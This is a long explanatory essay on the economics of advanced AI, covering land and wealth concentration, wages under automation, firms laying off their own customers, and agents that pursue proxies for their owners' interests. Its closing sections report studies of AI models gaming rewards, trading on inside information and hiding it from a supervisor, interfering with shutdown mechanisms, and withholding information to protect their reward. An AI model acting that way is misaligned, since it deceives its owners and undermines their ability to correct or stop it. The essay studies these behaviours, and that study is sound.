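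Hungry people would spend a larger fraction of their wealth on farmland. If they raised it tenfold and the funds didn't, they would hold about 34 plots in year 90 instead of 5. But this would delay the decline by only 35 years, even if the extra spending didn't slow the growth of their wealth. Farmland may also be worth less to the funds than to people. The funds would bid for land suited to solar panels or data centres and leave the rest to farmers.

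The result changes if people own the plots from the start and keep them. A farmer who owns her field can keep growing food on it however much the funds offer. If she rents it to a fund instead, her income rises with the funds' wealth. If a year's rent on all the plots came to 1% of the economy's wealth, the owners of 95 plots would receive about 265 units in year 90, equal to a fifth of all the other wealth people held. People's wealth would then grow much faster than 3% a year, so the example works only if people own little of what becomes scarce.

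A farmer who sold her field in year 0 and invested the money at 3% could buy back only about a twentieth of it in year 90. She might struggle to keep the field, too, because an annual tax on its market value would rise 279-fold along with the price, and she couldn't pay that if she only grew her own food.

Treating people as a single owner ignores differences in who owns the land. If a tenth of the population owns it, the other nine tenths still have to bid against the funds. In Korinek's work on machine labour, the owners of land and other resources in fixed supply eventually receive all the gains from the new technology, and workers lose. He adds that a government can tax these resources and share out the proceeds without reducing production, because taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of land.

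### How long could the funds keep growing at 10%?

The worked example depends on a gap of seven percentage points lasting 90 years. If the funds grew at 5% instead of 10%, they would take about 153 years to catch up.

A small fund can grow at 10% a year in a slow economy by winning business from others, but a fund that owns nearly everything has little left to win. It can keep growing at that rate only if the whole economy grows almost as fast. In the example, total wealth grows by 3.4% in the first year and by 9.7% a year around year 90. The example therefore assumes that the reinvestment loop works and that no shortage of workers, copper or power stops it.

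It also assumes that buying more robots stays worthwhile no matter how many there already are. Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, raises this objection to Trammell and Patel's forecast of ever-rising inequality. He argues that for capital income to dwarf wages by accumulation alone, the return on capital must always exceed depreciation plus the return savers require to delay spending. If robots lose 5% of their value each year and savers want 4%, investment in additional robots stops once they earn less than 9%. Albrecht finds it extreme to assume that returns never fall that far. His objection has less force if machines can replace people in every task, because a shortage of workers would then no longer reduce the return on extra machines, though a shortage of land still could.

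The funds' final share depends heavily on how quickly their advantage shrinks. If their seven-point lead shrank by 5% a year, halving about every 14 years, their share would level off at about 17%. If it shrank by 2% a year, halving about every 34 years, they would end up with about 60%. These funds don't exist yet, so nobody has evidence of how quickly their lead would shrink. Trammell and Patel expect the advantage to last under full automation, and think the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated of today's investors in AI could end up owning nearly everything. Those owners would be people, but the effect on everyone else's share would be the same if machines owned the faster-growing funds.

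A tax could narrow the gap too. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, compare taxing autonomous AI systems to harvesting from a growing stock, because taking more now leaves less to grow. In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax on such systems' capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, which they put at around 4%. In the example, a 4% tax would reduce the funds' growth to 5.6%, and they would draw level in about year 118 instead of year 45, even if people spent all the revenue.

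Energy may set the firmest limit. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, consider a case where AI raises the growth of electricity use from 3% to 15% a year. The time until demand exhausts any given resource is inversely proportional to the growth rate. Demand would grow a millionfold in about 470 years at 3%, but in about 99 years at 15%. At the faster rate, a source twice as big would last only five years longer. Wealth can grow without a proportional increase in energy use, so these figures don't show when the funds would have to stop growing. Stopping also wouldn't restore what people had already lost. If both sides stopped growing in year 30, people would keep 73% of the wealth to bid with, but if they stopped in year 60, people would have 27%.

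## Would people still be needed as workers or as customers?

The land auction assumed that people's wealth grows by 3% a year. Most people own little and live on wages, so for them the outcome depends on whether employers still pay for their time. Firms have also needed people as customers. A common objection to the scenario is that automation would defeat itself, because workers without pay can't buy what the machines make.

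### An hour of slower work

Comparative advantage is the standard reason to expect that people will always have something to sell. Suppose an AI agent can write 12 contracts or answer 60 letters in an hour, while a clerk can write one contract or answer 20 letters. The agent is better at both jobs. But writing a contract takes the agent as long as answering 5 letters, and it takes the clerk as long as answering 20. The clerk therefore gives up fewer contracts for each letter she answers, which gives her a comparative advantage in letters. If she answers 20 letters for the agent's owner, the agent saves 20 minutes and writes four more contracts. The owner can keep two and give her two, which is one more than she could have written herself in that hour.

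How much the clerk gains depends on how scarce the agent's time is. If the owner can rent another hour of compute (the computing capacity that AI systems run on) for $1.50, the 20 letters cost him a third of that, or $0.50. The cost of compute that can do the same work caps her wage, so he won't pay her more than $0.50 for her hour, however much she used to earn. They can still trade, since he saves money by paying her $0.40, but even at $0.50 an hour she would earn only $1,000 in a working year of 2,000 hours.

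The ceiling on her wage can start high and fall later. If the compute to do an hour of her work costs $16 now and the price of compute halves every two years, the same work will cost $0.50 in ten years. The ceiling also depends on what else the compute could be used for. If drug companies would pay $60 for an hour of the agent's time, using that hour for letters would cost the owner $60 in lost rent, and he would pay the clerk up to $20. A shortage of compute could therefore protect wages for a time, but it also gives manufacturers a reason to build more chips.

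Whether she can live on $1,000 a year depends on prices. Machines may also make her clothes and furniture very cheaply, but her food and flat need land and energy, which machine owners may be bidding for.

In the early 1980s, the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses, which tractors gradually replaced on farms. The comparison shows that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee anyone a living. A farmer with one tractor could still have benefited from using a horse for the lightest jobs, but the benefit was worth less than the hay the horse ate. Without the horse, the farmer could use the hayfields to grow something else.

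Leontief's comparison of workers to horses has several weak points. Horses sold little except their strength, while people have repeatedly moved to new kinds of work, though this matters less if machines can learn that work as quickly as people do. Unlike horses, people can vote and own shares in the companies whose machines replace them. Horses' owners also decided how many of them to breed. Customers didn't mind whether a horse or a tractor had ploughed a field, but many parents would mind whether a person or a machine taught their children. Most of these differences give people other sources of income or power but don't raise their wages. The comparison is therefore more useful as a warning about wages than as a forecast of what will happen to people.

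### A race between automation and investment

Wages don't have to fall as machines improve. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) sets out when they would fall and when they wouldn't. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do every task a person can.) The paper's model divides all work into tiny tasks and ranks them by how much computation a machine would need to do them. Adding up a column of figures needs hardly any, while walking over rough ground needs a lot. Machines can do every task below a certain threshold, which rises over time, and only people can do the tasks above it. The tasks complement each other, so more output from one is a poor substitute for missing output from another.

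A small example using their equations shows how wages can rise or fall. In it, people supply one unit of work, and a unit of machinery does any automated task as well as a person. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another, is 0.5.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Units of machinery | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9 | 9 | 3.24 |
| 95% | 9 | 10 | 1.00 |
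| 95% | 39 | 39 | 3.80 |
| 100% | 39 | 40 | 1.00 |

When the automated share rises from 80% to 95%, the tasks that still need people can employ only half the workforce. The other half have to do jobs that machines can also do, for what a machine would earn. Workers in the jobs that only people can do can't demand more, because the others would replace them. Everyone's wage therefore falls by 69%, even though output has risen by 11%. Once investment has raised the stock of machinery to 39 units, the last 5% of tasks limit total output, people are scarce again, and the wage recovers. At full automation the wage drops back to 1, and further investment doesn't raise it.

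Wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation and whether machines can eventually do every task. Korinek and Suh find that if human tasks have no maximum complexity and enough of them are very complex, wages can rise forever. If too few are very complex, wages eventually collapse. If there is a maximum, perhaps because the human brain can do only so much computation, machines can do every task within a finite time, and wages collapse however much people save.

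They simulate four cases. In the first, machines automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each period, and output and wages both grow about as fast as they have in rich countries over the past century. In the next two, full automation arrives after 20 years and after five. Output then grows about ten times faster than in the first case, but wages collapse as full automation approaches. In the last case, AI quickly takes over a large block of work, such as office jobs, and leaves a long tail of harder tasks. Wages collapse, then recover once enough capital has accumulated, though the recovery may do little for workers who went years without an income.

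Several extensions of the model change the outlook for wages. Scarce minerals make it worse, and can cause the economy to stagnate and wages to collapse. Automating research improves it, because faster innovation raises the return to labour as well as capital. Wages can keep growing if there are enough "nostalgic jobs", such as priest or judge, which society reserves for people even when machines could do them. Deliberately slowing automation would also help workers, but society would give up a growing fraction of its output. When workers differ in skill, an ever smaller group of superstars may earn rising wages while most people's work loses its value.

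A 2025 model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, summarised in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), gives a milder result for wages. In the model, machines eventually do all the work that is essential for growth, and wages settle at the value of the compute needed to replace a person's skill. Total wages are no lower than before AGI, but workers' share of output approaches zero because output grows with the supply of compute. If total wages stay at 60 units while output grows from 100 to 6,000, workers' share falls from 60% to 1%, leaving them little power to compete for land.

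Restrepo's result and the collapse in the table can both be right. In the table, workers lose because machines that used to complement them start to compete with them. Workers who could carry on producing and trading as before need not become poorer just because machines produced more. But they would need to keep the tools and land they work with, and some of them could still become poorer even if workers as a group did not.

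Restrepo concludes that people's work would not be missed. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* disputes this because somebody still has to check that the machines' output does what people intended. On this view, the cost of human checking limits growth, not the cost of automation, and people move into setting goals, checking results and taking on legal liability. That would keep some people's work valuable, but the argument doesn't show how many checkers an economy needs or why machines couldn't eventually do much of the checking. Labour's share of output would also stay above zero if essential physical work remained too expensive to automate, which is the obstacle described in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*.

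### Working beside far abler agents

Two papers seem to disagree about whether people would keep any place in an economy with superintelligent agents. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, find that people might keep one. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, find that the strong and the weak would stop trading with each other.

Imas and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, illustrate their model with an economy of fourteen people. Six are good at coding and poor at writing, six are the reverse, and two are poor at both but good at helping others work together. A firm needs both skills, so a coder working alone has a competence of 1.8, while an equal mix of coders and writers has 5. Teams of people can therefore beat an AI that is better than the average person. Running one copy of the AI costs 1 unit, and a person who can't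 earn at least 0.25 stays at home.

Before AI arrives, the coders and writers earn 4.15 each and the coordinators 2.41. An AI that matches the average person lowers these wages to 2.90 and 1.30, but nobody loses a job. If the AI then surpasses everyone at coding and writing but remains mediocre at coordination, the coders and writers earn 0.39 and the coordinators 0.48. If it surpasses everyone at coordination too, the coordinators lose their jobs. The coders and writers still have work, in a small market where an AI firm can't fully use its advantages of scale.

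They keep that work because they accept so little for it. In this model, a firm offers a worker the rental price of a machine multiplied by the number of machines she replaces, so the clerk who replaces a third of a $1.50 machine is offered $0.50. When Imas and colleagues raise the lowest acceptable wage from 0.25 to 1, the cost of an AI copy, firms replace workers with AI. In one example, the AI has less than half the coding skill of the best coders, but all twelve coders and writers lose their jobs at once when better coordination makes all-AI firms cheaper than all-human ones. In another, a mixed firm replaces its specialists gradually. More generally, no firm employs anyone if machines cost no more than the lowest wage people will accept and beat every possible human team at everything. The paper's more hopeful result also applies only near the threshold of superintelligence, and Imas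 and colleagues don't consider what happens to employment if the AI improves further.

Cai and colleagues model where money goes in the long run. Each agent, whether a person or an AI, divides its spending between its own products and those of others in proportions that never change. The total amount of money is fixed. If two agents spend everything on each other's products, each holds half the money. If one instead spends only on its own products while the other keeps buying from it, the first eventually holds all the money. An agent will therefore buy from the other only if this at least doubles the benefit it gets from each dollar. Suppose a person gets 10 units of benefit per dollar from her own work and 15 from an AI's. If she bought from the AI, she would have half the money and get 7.5 units for every dollar in the economy, but if she spent only on her own work, she would have all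 the money and get 10, so she doesn't buy. If the AI's work gave her 25 units per dollar, she would buy it, because half of 25 is more than 10.

The next example has two powerful AI agents and two people. Everyone, including the AI agents, gets more per dollar from either AI agent than from either person. The AI agents therefore have no reason to buy from people, and people never get back the money they spend on AI. A person who keeps buying from the AI agents ends up with nothing. In every equilibrium, meaning every outcome in which no person or AI agent could gain by changing only their own spending, the AI agents trade only with each other and people trade only with each other, so people gain nothing from the AI agents.

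This contradicts comparative advantage only because the benefit per dollar is fixed. At $1.50 an hour, the agent in the earlier example answers 40 letters per dollar. If the clerk charges $1 an hour, she answers only 20 per dollar and nobody hires her, but at $0.40 an hour she answers 50 per dollar and the agent's owner hires her. Her price cut breaks the assumption that the AI always offers more for the money. But if she needs $1 an hour to eat, she can't cut her price that far, and trade stops as Cai and colleagues predict. In both papers, then, people's place in the economy depends on the gap between what a machine costs and what a person needs to live.

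People who lost all trade with machines could still work for each other, as they do in Cai and colleagues' model. They would be about as well off as before if they had somewhere to live and grow food. Neither model includes competition for land, which would make this separate economy hard to maintain. The trading model also leaves out people who own an AI agent and live on its earnings.

### Ten firms that lay off their own customers

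Employers that no longer needed workers might still need customers. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) ask why firms would lay off people whose spending they all depend on, even when every manager can see the consequences.

Suppose ten identical firms sell to the same customers and divide the revenue equally. A worker earns 100, and a machine can do her job for 70. She spends half her pay on the ten firms' goods and finds no other income after losing her job. A firm that replaces her saves 30. The ten firms together lose 50 in sales, but the firm that replaced her loses only 5 of that, so it gains 25 even though the ten firms as a group lose 20.

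If each of the ten firms has 100 such jobs and automates them all, each saves 3,000 but loses 5,000 in sales, leaving it 2,000 worse off. A firm that keeps its workers while the other nine automate loses 4,500 in sales and saves nothing. Each firm does better by automating whatever its rivals do, so warning managers about the danger doesn't stop them. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Competition makes the problem worse. A monopolist would bear the whole loss of 50 and keep the worker. With two firms, a firm that automates bears 25 of the loss and gains 5 overall. With a hundred, it bears only 0.50 and gains 29.50. In the full model, fitting machines into the firm costs more with each further job, so firms may automate only some jobs. In an illustration by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, a machine costs 30% of a wage, workers spend half their income on the industry's goods, and other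 sources replace 30% of lost pay. Many small firms would then automate twice as many jobs as would maximise their combined profit.

Better machines don't solve the problem either. If they produce more than people did, each firm expects to take customers from its rivals, but all the firms expand and the gains cancel out. Falling wages weaken the incentive to automate, but they stop automation completely only once workers earn almost as little as machines cost. Wages held that low would reduce workers' spending, just as the layoffs would have.

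Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend correcting this with a tax on each automated job, equal to the loss that the firm imposes on the others. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax. In the example, the tax is 45. The firm that would save 30 by automating and lose 5 in sales would also pay the 45, so it would lose 20, the same as the ten firms' combined loss without the tax. It therefore keeps the worker. If automating a different job would save 60, the firm would still gain 10 after tax and would automate it, as it should, because the ten firms together would also gain 10.

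The other policies in the paper leave some or all of the private gain of 25 in place:

- A universal basic income gives customers the same amount of money whether or not the firm automates, so it doesn't change the firm's choice. It does protect people's living standards.
- A 40% tax on profits leaves the firm with 15 of its 25, which is still a reason to go ahead.
- Giving workers a share of profits returns some spending to the firms, but workers spend only part of their income on these goods, so the problem shrinks without disappearing.
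- An agreement among the firms would break down, because each gains by cheating and can't easily observe how much its rivals automate.
- Retraining reduces the lost spending. If the dismissed worker finds a job at 60% of her old pay, sales fall by only 20, and the firms as a group gain from replacing her.

The claim that only a tax works assumes that dismissed workers don't recover their full income. If they did, there would be no loss to correct, and if they moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little and a subsidy would make sense. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider full recovery unlikely, since past layoffs have usually caused large, lasting losses of earnings. But they describe their result as a vulnerability, not a current crisis, because layoffs haven't reached the scale it requires. The tax would also be hard to run, because officials would have to measure how many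 jobs each firm has automated, and a tax in one country could push the automation to another.

The model also shows less of a collapse than the paper's title suggests. In the basic version, firms produce as many goods after the layoffs as before and sell all of them at a lower price, so people who still have an income can buy more with each dollar. The paper's measure of the loss adds up money incomes and leaves out this gain. The paper is a serious argument about wasteful layoffs and falling profits, but it doesn't show that production would stop.

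### A monopolist that produces less

*Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?* (Barkan, 2024) describes another way production could fall. In its model economy, one firm is the only seller of goods and the only employer. At first, the firm's machines need workers. Then a new way to use the same machines without workers becomes steadily more productive. The stock of machines is fixed, and the workers own none of it.

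With Barkan's main set of values, the firm at first produces roughly 100 units and pays about 45 of them in wages, leaving 55 for the firm and the machine owners. Nothing changes for a long time as the new technology improves. Then, within a narrow range of further improvement, the firm dismisses its whole workforce. Output falls by 40%, to 60 units, but with no wages to pay, the firm and the machine owners keep all 60, up from 55. The technology has to improve by about two thirds more before output returns to 100.

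This firm produces less because it prefers 60 units without a wage bill to 100 units with one, not because it lacks customers. Barkan's result also requires a firm without rivals, whereas a monopolist would prevent the losses in *The AI Layoff Trap*. In models with competitive markets, more productive machines generally raise output. A government that broke up large firms could therefore reduce the danger Barkan describes but increase the one in *The AI Layoff Trap*.

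Barkan presents the model as a counterexample to the belief that better technology always raises output, not as a picture of a real economy. With some values, output does not drop, and the assumption that the stock of machines is fixed is plausible only if AI improves much faster than firms can build more of them. But while output is down, there is less to share, so a basic income could not make everybody as well off as before. Barkan suggests that requiring the firm to support workers it dismisses might delay the switch until machines are good enough to prevent a drop, but has not tested this in the model.

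### Who would buy the output?

The claim that an economy without paid people must collapse overlooks where the money goes. If a bakery sells $100 of bread and pays no wages, the $100 goes to its suppliers, its lenders, its owners and the tax office. Total spending falls only if they hold on to the money. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, and workers have been earning and consuming 60 of them. After full automation, other buyers could keep sales at 100 in several ways:

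| | Workers' households consume | Owners consume | New machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Owners spend the extra income on themselves | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Owners invest the extra income | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| The state taxes it and pays it to households | 60 | 20 | 20 |

Korinek and Suh's simulations, in which output soars while wages collapse, also show that an economy can grow without wages. But the simulations assume one representative household that both supplies the labour and owns the capital, so the income always goes to someone who will spend or invest it. The simulations therefore can't show how quickly real owners would replace the spending of the workers they dismissed.

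Owners may not want 60 more units of bread and clothes. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, owners in the ten-firm example would have to spend at least 167% of the firm's saving on the industry's goods to make up for the lost sales, which is impossible. But this counts only the 30 that the firm saves. The 70 it pays for the machine is income to chip makers and power companies. If they and the firm's owners together spent half of the 100 on the ten firms' goods, as the worker did, sales wouldn't fall. They probably wouldn't spend that much, but the money they don't spend on bread can go to houses, travel, medical research or private armies.

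If firms relied on owners' spending, they would shift from producing what most people need to producing what owners want. People without capital would have to sell owners something that a machine can't supply, such as live music or human company. If owners spent 10 of their 80 units on such services, workers would earn 10 units, down from 60. An owner who wanted a larger estate could also outbid them for their land.

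Investment could also replace household demand, and people would benefit even less. If each unit of machinery produces 0.3 units a year, as in an earlier example, the additional 60 units of machinery would add 18 units to the next year's output, before wear and tear. The owners could invest that too. Most of the economy would then consist of machines that make machines, much as in the production web, and it would compete with people for power and sites. It could run without mass consumers for as long as owners, or the funds acting for them, wanted larger holdings. It would be less stable than an economy that sells consumer goods, because investors might suddenly doubt that anyone would ever pay for what the new machines produce.

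In the table, households without capital consume as much as before only if they receive public transfers. Their spending would still direct production towards food and homes, but they would lose the influence that comes from being able to quit a job. The transfers would be easier to fund if output grew, since a payment of 60 units takes 60% of an output of 100 but only 6% of an output of 1,000. The same payment might buy less land, however, and households would depend on a government that no longer needed their work or the taxes on their wages.

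Any of these replacements could arrive late. Firms can dismiss workers within months, while owners may take years to find new uses for the money and parliaments may take years to agree on a payment. Sales and profits could fall in the meantime, and Barkan notes that a large enough drop in output could cause a financial crisis and delay AI development. Such a slump might slow the growth of machine-run firms, but it would hurt families who live paycheck to paycheck long before it hurt the owners.

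## Why might an agent hired to earn money stop serving its owner?

In most of the models so far, the owners of machines do well even when workers do badly. In the production web, owners end up badly off too, and Christiano asked Critch when a firm would stop serving its shareholders and start working against them. One answer is that the agent pursues a proxy for its owner's interests, such as the bakery's reported profit. As it gets better at raising the proxy, it may do more harm to the interests the proxy leaves out.

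### What the instructions leave out

An owner could rely on her agent to keep serving her if she could write a complete contingent contract, which specifies what the agent receives for every action in every possible situation. Economists and lawyers have long considered such contracts impossible to write in practice. Even a simple promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 has no term for a hurricane that destroys the crop, or for rotten peas. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, take this example from contract law and argue that AI designers face the same obstacles when they choose a reward, the score that a system learns to increase.

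Some gaps in a contract arise because nobody can foresee every situation. The bakery owner, for example, can't add a term about servicing the ovens until she thinks of it. Other gaps remain because closing them would take too much time, or because no court could establish whether the agent had kept the promise. People also leave gaps on purpose and plan to renegotiate when they know more. The designer of an AI agent likewise overlooks side effects, runs out of time, or cares about something that no one knows how to turn into a score.

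Human workers fill many of the gaps in their contracts themselves. Suppose a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room, and a vase stands in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because its reward doesn't depend on vases. A human mover whose contract doesn't mention vases either would walk around it, because law and custom in effect add terms to her contract. She knows that she might have to pay for the damage or lose her job, and she would probably feel ashamed.

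Whether the robot should avoid breaking the vase depends on the circumstances, so a fixed rule protecting vases wouldn't be enough. If the boxes hold equipment for injured patients, few people would mind a broken vase, unless the patients hold it sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want systems that can predict what a community would condemn and count that against an action when deciding what to do. Language models learn a good deal about such judgements from human writing, so prediction is probably a smaller obstacle now than it was in 2018, but an agent can predict that people will object and still ignore the objection.

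More precise incentives can make matters worse. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving. If a garage pays mechanics for each repair, they may persuade customers to buy repairs they don't need. Economists concluded in the 1990s that an employer should sometimes reward the measurable part of a job less strongly than she could, to protect the part she can't measure. A firm that rewards its software only for reported profit instead puts all the incentive on the measurable part.

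### A budget of 100

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyze how much harm an incomplete measure of a person's goals can cause. In their model, resources are limited, and a person cares about several things and always prefers more of each. A machine keeps rearranging the world to raise a proxy that counts only some of those things.

Suppose the bakery has a budget of 100 units to divide among four goods: sales, cost savings, the condition of the ovens and customers' trust. The owner's benefit from each good is the square root of the amount spent on it, so each extra unit helps her less than the one before. The software's proxy for her benefit counts only sales and cost savings.

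| Stage | Sales | Cost savings | Ovens | Trust | Proxy score | Owner's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 10 | 10 | 40 | 40 | 6.3 | 19.0 |
| Early | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Later | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 12.6 | 19.0 |
| End | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy score rises at every stage. The owner gains at first, because the old manager had neglected sales, but she ends up 25% worse off than before she installed the software. The early gains give her a reason to trust the software with more decisions.

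The first theorem in the paper covers the last row. If the machine's changes settle down, every good the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible level, because the machine could trade any that remained for more of something the proxy counts. This doesn't have to hurt anyone. If the owner valued every unit of every good equally, however much of it she already had, her benefit would be 100 in all four rows.

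A second theorem gives two conditions under which a loss is certain. First, any sufficiently large change to the world must be either impossible or bad for the person. This is usually true when people value each extra unit of a good less the more they have, as in the table. Second, at least one good left out of the proxy must be able to fall far enough. The loss in the example is limited because an oven can't become worse than useless, but it could be much larger if the agent can also run up debts in the owner's name. When the first condition holds, the person ends up below any given level of benefit if an omitted good can fall far enough. Choosing different goods for the proxy doesn't prevent this as long as it leaves something out.

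The theorems assume that the machine pushes the proxy as high as possible and that nobody ever changes the proxy. A mediocre manager might have stopped at the second row, where the owner was best off. More capable software pushes the proxy further, which is why *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites the result alongside proposals to limit how strongly a system optimises.

The owner's other option is to change the proxy, for example by telling the software to count ovens instead of sales when the ovens start to fail. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeated corrections like this can keep improving her position if she names the things that matter most to her at each point, and if the software wastes no resources and makes only small changes between corrections. If it might waste resources without limit, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off at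 once. They also consider software that leaves everything outside its proxy untouched. Every gain in the proxy would then be a real gain, but it is hard to make software preserve a long list of things that nobody has written down.

To correct an agent, its owner needs information as well as the right to intervene. Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the ability to get one's decisions carried out. Critch's boards keep their formal authority but lose real authority when they cancel their meetings. An agent could also weaken its owner's control through its own actions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a system that expects people to rewrite its reward may withhold information to keep the one it has.

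### Money as a means and money as an end

Profit is useful to an owner because she can spend it on whatever she likes, but it is a safe measure of an agent's work only if the agent treats it as a means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyzes mathematically what happens when an agent treats a means as an end. In its canonical example, a system receives a small reward for reaching a stage on the way to its goal, and the best strategy under that reward is to stay at that stage forever.

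Suppose a charity's agent earns 100 points for each clinic it completes, and 5 points for each month in which it holds enough money to build one. Building a clinic empties the account, and the agent then needs about 100 months to save up again. An agent that keeps building averages about 1 point a month, while one that holds on to the money gets 5, so the agent with the higher score never builds a clinic. This happens even though the designer valued a month with a full account at only a twentieth of a clinic. The theorem concerns a specially constructed example, so it shows that a small error can do severe damage, not that small errors usually do.

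An agent may also take risks that its owner would refuse. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) examines agents whose task ends when they run out of resources, while their owner bears any further losses. Suppose a trading agent has $50,000 and stops when the account is empty. It can make a bet with equal chances of winning $100,000 and losing $300,000. The agent's score can fall by at most $50,000, so the bet raises it by $25,000 on average. The owner has to pay the remaining $250,000 if the bet fails, and so loses $100,000 on average. A human trader with a guaranteed salary and a large bonus faces a similar temptation.

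### When checking costs more than doing

An owner who noticed these problems in time could step in, but *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Catalini, Hui and Wu, gives reasons to expect that many won't. It compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of verification, which means checking that the work does what people intended, not only that it scores well.

The cost of automation falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. In the model, verifying work costs w × t / S, where w is an expert's wage, t is the time until a mistake becomes visible, and S is the expert's experience. That time can be milliseconds for a programming error or years for a bad investment. Firms use an agent when it costs less than a person, and they check its work only when the check costs less than they are willing to pay for safety. They therefore leave agents unsupervised on tasks that are cheap to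 automate but expensive to check.

Leaving an agent's work unchecked can be the profitable choice for its owner. Suppose a law firm's software drafts a contract for $2 that used to take $200 of a lawyer's time. An expert check costs $80 and would catch every error. Unchecked errors cost the firm $50 on average and its clients $450. The firm saves $30 by skipping the check, but the firm and its clients together end up $420 worse off.

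Automation can also make checks more expensive, because experts learn their trade through the routine work that agents take over. In the simplest version of the model, experience levels off at the share of time people spend on routine work and practice, divided by the share of experience they lose each year. If they spend 40% of their time on routine work and 10% on practice, and lose a tenth of their experience each year, it levels off at 5. If routine work falls to 10% of their time, it levels off at 2, and a check costs two and a half times as much at the same wage. Simulated practice could make up the difference, but it costs money. Meanwhile, the remaining experts' corrections provide training data for the software that may replace them.

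A second AI may be a cheap way to check an agent's work, but it helps less if both AIs have the same blind spots. Suppose the agent makes a mistake in 10% of cases. A checker that catches nine out of ten mistakes leaves errors in only 1% of cases. But a checker that learned from the same data as the agent may miss many of the same mistakes. If it catches only two out of ten, errors remain in 8% of cases, and the owner may trust the work more than before.

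### The resource leak

Catalini and colleagues add up the resulting waste across the economy. They call it X_A:

X_A = (1 − alignment) × (1 − verified share) × agent labour

Alignment runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely agents follow what people intend. The verified share is the fraction of agents' work that people can afford to check. The model multiplies the shortfall in alignment by the unverified share, so either perfect alignment or complete checking would stop the leak. It subtracts the leak, X_A, from output before people can consume or invest it.

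| | Early economy | Later economy |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Verified share | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Agent labour | 50 | 500 |
| Leak | 4 | 140 |
| Output | 100 | 300 |
| Left for consumption and investment | 96 | 160 |

Alignment falls in this example because, in the model, people have to maintain it. If the pressure on agents to drift from people's aims is a quarter as strong as people's efforts to correct them, alignment settles at 0.8. If the pressure rises to two thirds as strong, alignment settles at 0.6.

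The leak grows from 4% of output to 47%, but people still have more left than before. They would become poorer only if the leak outgrew output by a wider margin. If agent labour rose to 800 and output stayed at 300, the leak would be 224, leaving people only 76 units, even though official figures would still show an economy three times its original size.

Catalini and colleagues compare the leak to a predator that feeds on the surplus people would otherwise consume or invest. The comparison implies a limit that they don't emphasise, because predators that eat too much of their prey go hungry. The paper's equations imply a similar limit. Agent labour is proportional to computing power, which is a fixed fraction of all capital, so a leak that shrinks the capital stock also shrinks the number of agents. As long as alignment and the verified share hold steady, the leak makes the economy poorer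 in the same way as faster wear and tear on machinery. A collapse would require something more, such as a continuing decline in checking.

The paper predicts a sudden crisis rather than a slow decline, because hidden faults may come to light together. One of its examples is the home-buying business of the property company Zillow, which failed in 2021 after a pricing algorithm systematically overvalued houses. In that case the owner, Zillow, found out and stopped buying houses.

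Whether the resources the agents consume count as a loss depends on a value judgement. The model represents this judgement by a number between 0 and 1, which doesn't change how much people have left to eat. A value of 0 means that whatever the agents consume is waste, and 1 means that they count as humanity's descendants and the resources are their inheritance.

Nobody has measured the alignment or the verified share of an economy. Catalini and colleagues chose their equations partly because they are easy to work with, and the values in the table are only illustrative. Two of the assumptions make the leak look more harmful than it may be. The formula subtracts labour from goods, as if each unit of misdirected work used up exactly one unit of output. The model also assumes that unchecked work produces nothing useful, although goods that nobody has inspected can still be useful.

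The measurements in the paper come from other people's research. For example, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in 2025 that employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 16% relative to other workers. This fits the prediction about lost training, but it doesn't show that there will be too few experts later, which would take years to observe.

### Evidence that agents game their measures

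Machines have exploited badly chosen rewards for years. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a system that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing game in 2016. OpenAI rewarded it for scoring points, and it learned to circle the targets without ever finishing the race.

Language models have produced subtler cases, and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* reviews several of them. In 2023, Scheurer and colleagues put GPT-4 in charge of a simulated stock portfolio. It traded on inside information and then hid the reason for its trades from its supervisor, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone. In 2025, Schlatter and colleagues found that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. One model interfered in 79 of 100 runs, but in only 7 after the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Botelho and Wang reported in 2026 that models can learn to satisfy a fairness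 rule on the surface while still reasoning in a discriminatory way.

These experiments are good evidence that agents can pursue a measure at the expense of its purpose. Companies do the same when they tune products to pass a regulator's test without achieving what the test was for. The evidence is much weaker on how often agents would do this in an ordinary business, because researchers often design such experiments to bring the behaviour out, and AI companies have since replaced many of the models. Trials in which agents run shops or trade with one another are a more direct test. In the shutdown experiment, a plain instruction reduced the behaviour, which suggests that owners can prevent some of it with little effort.

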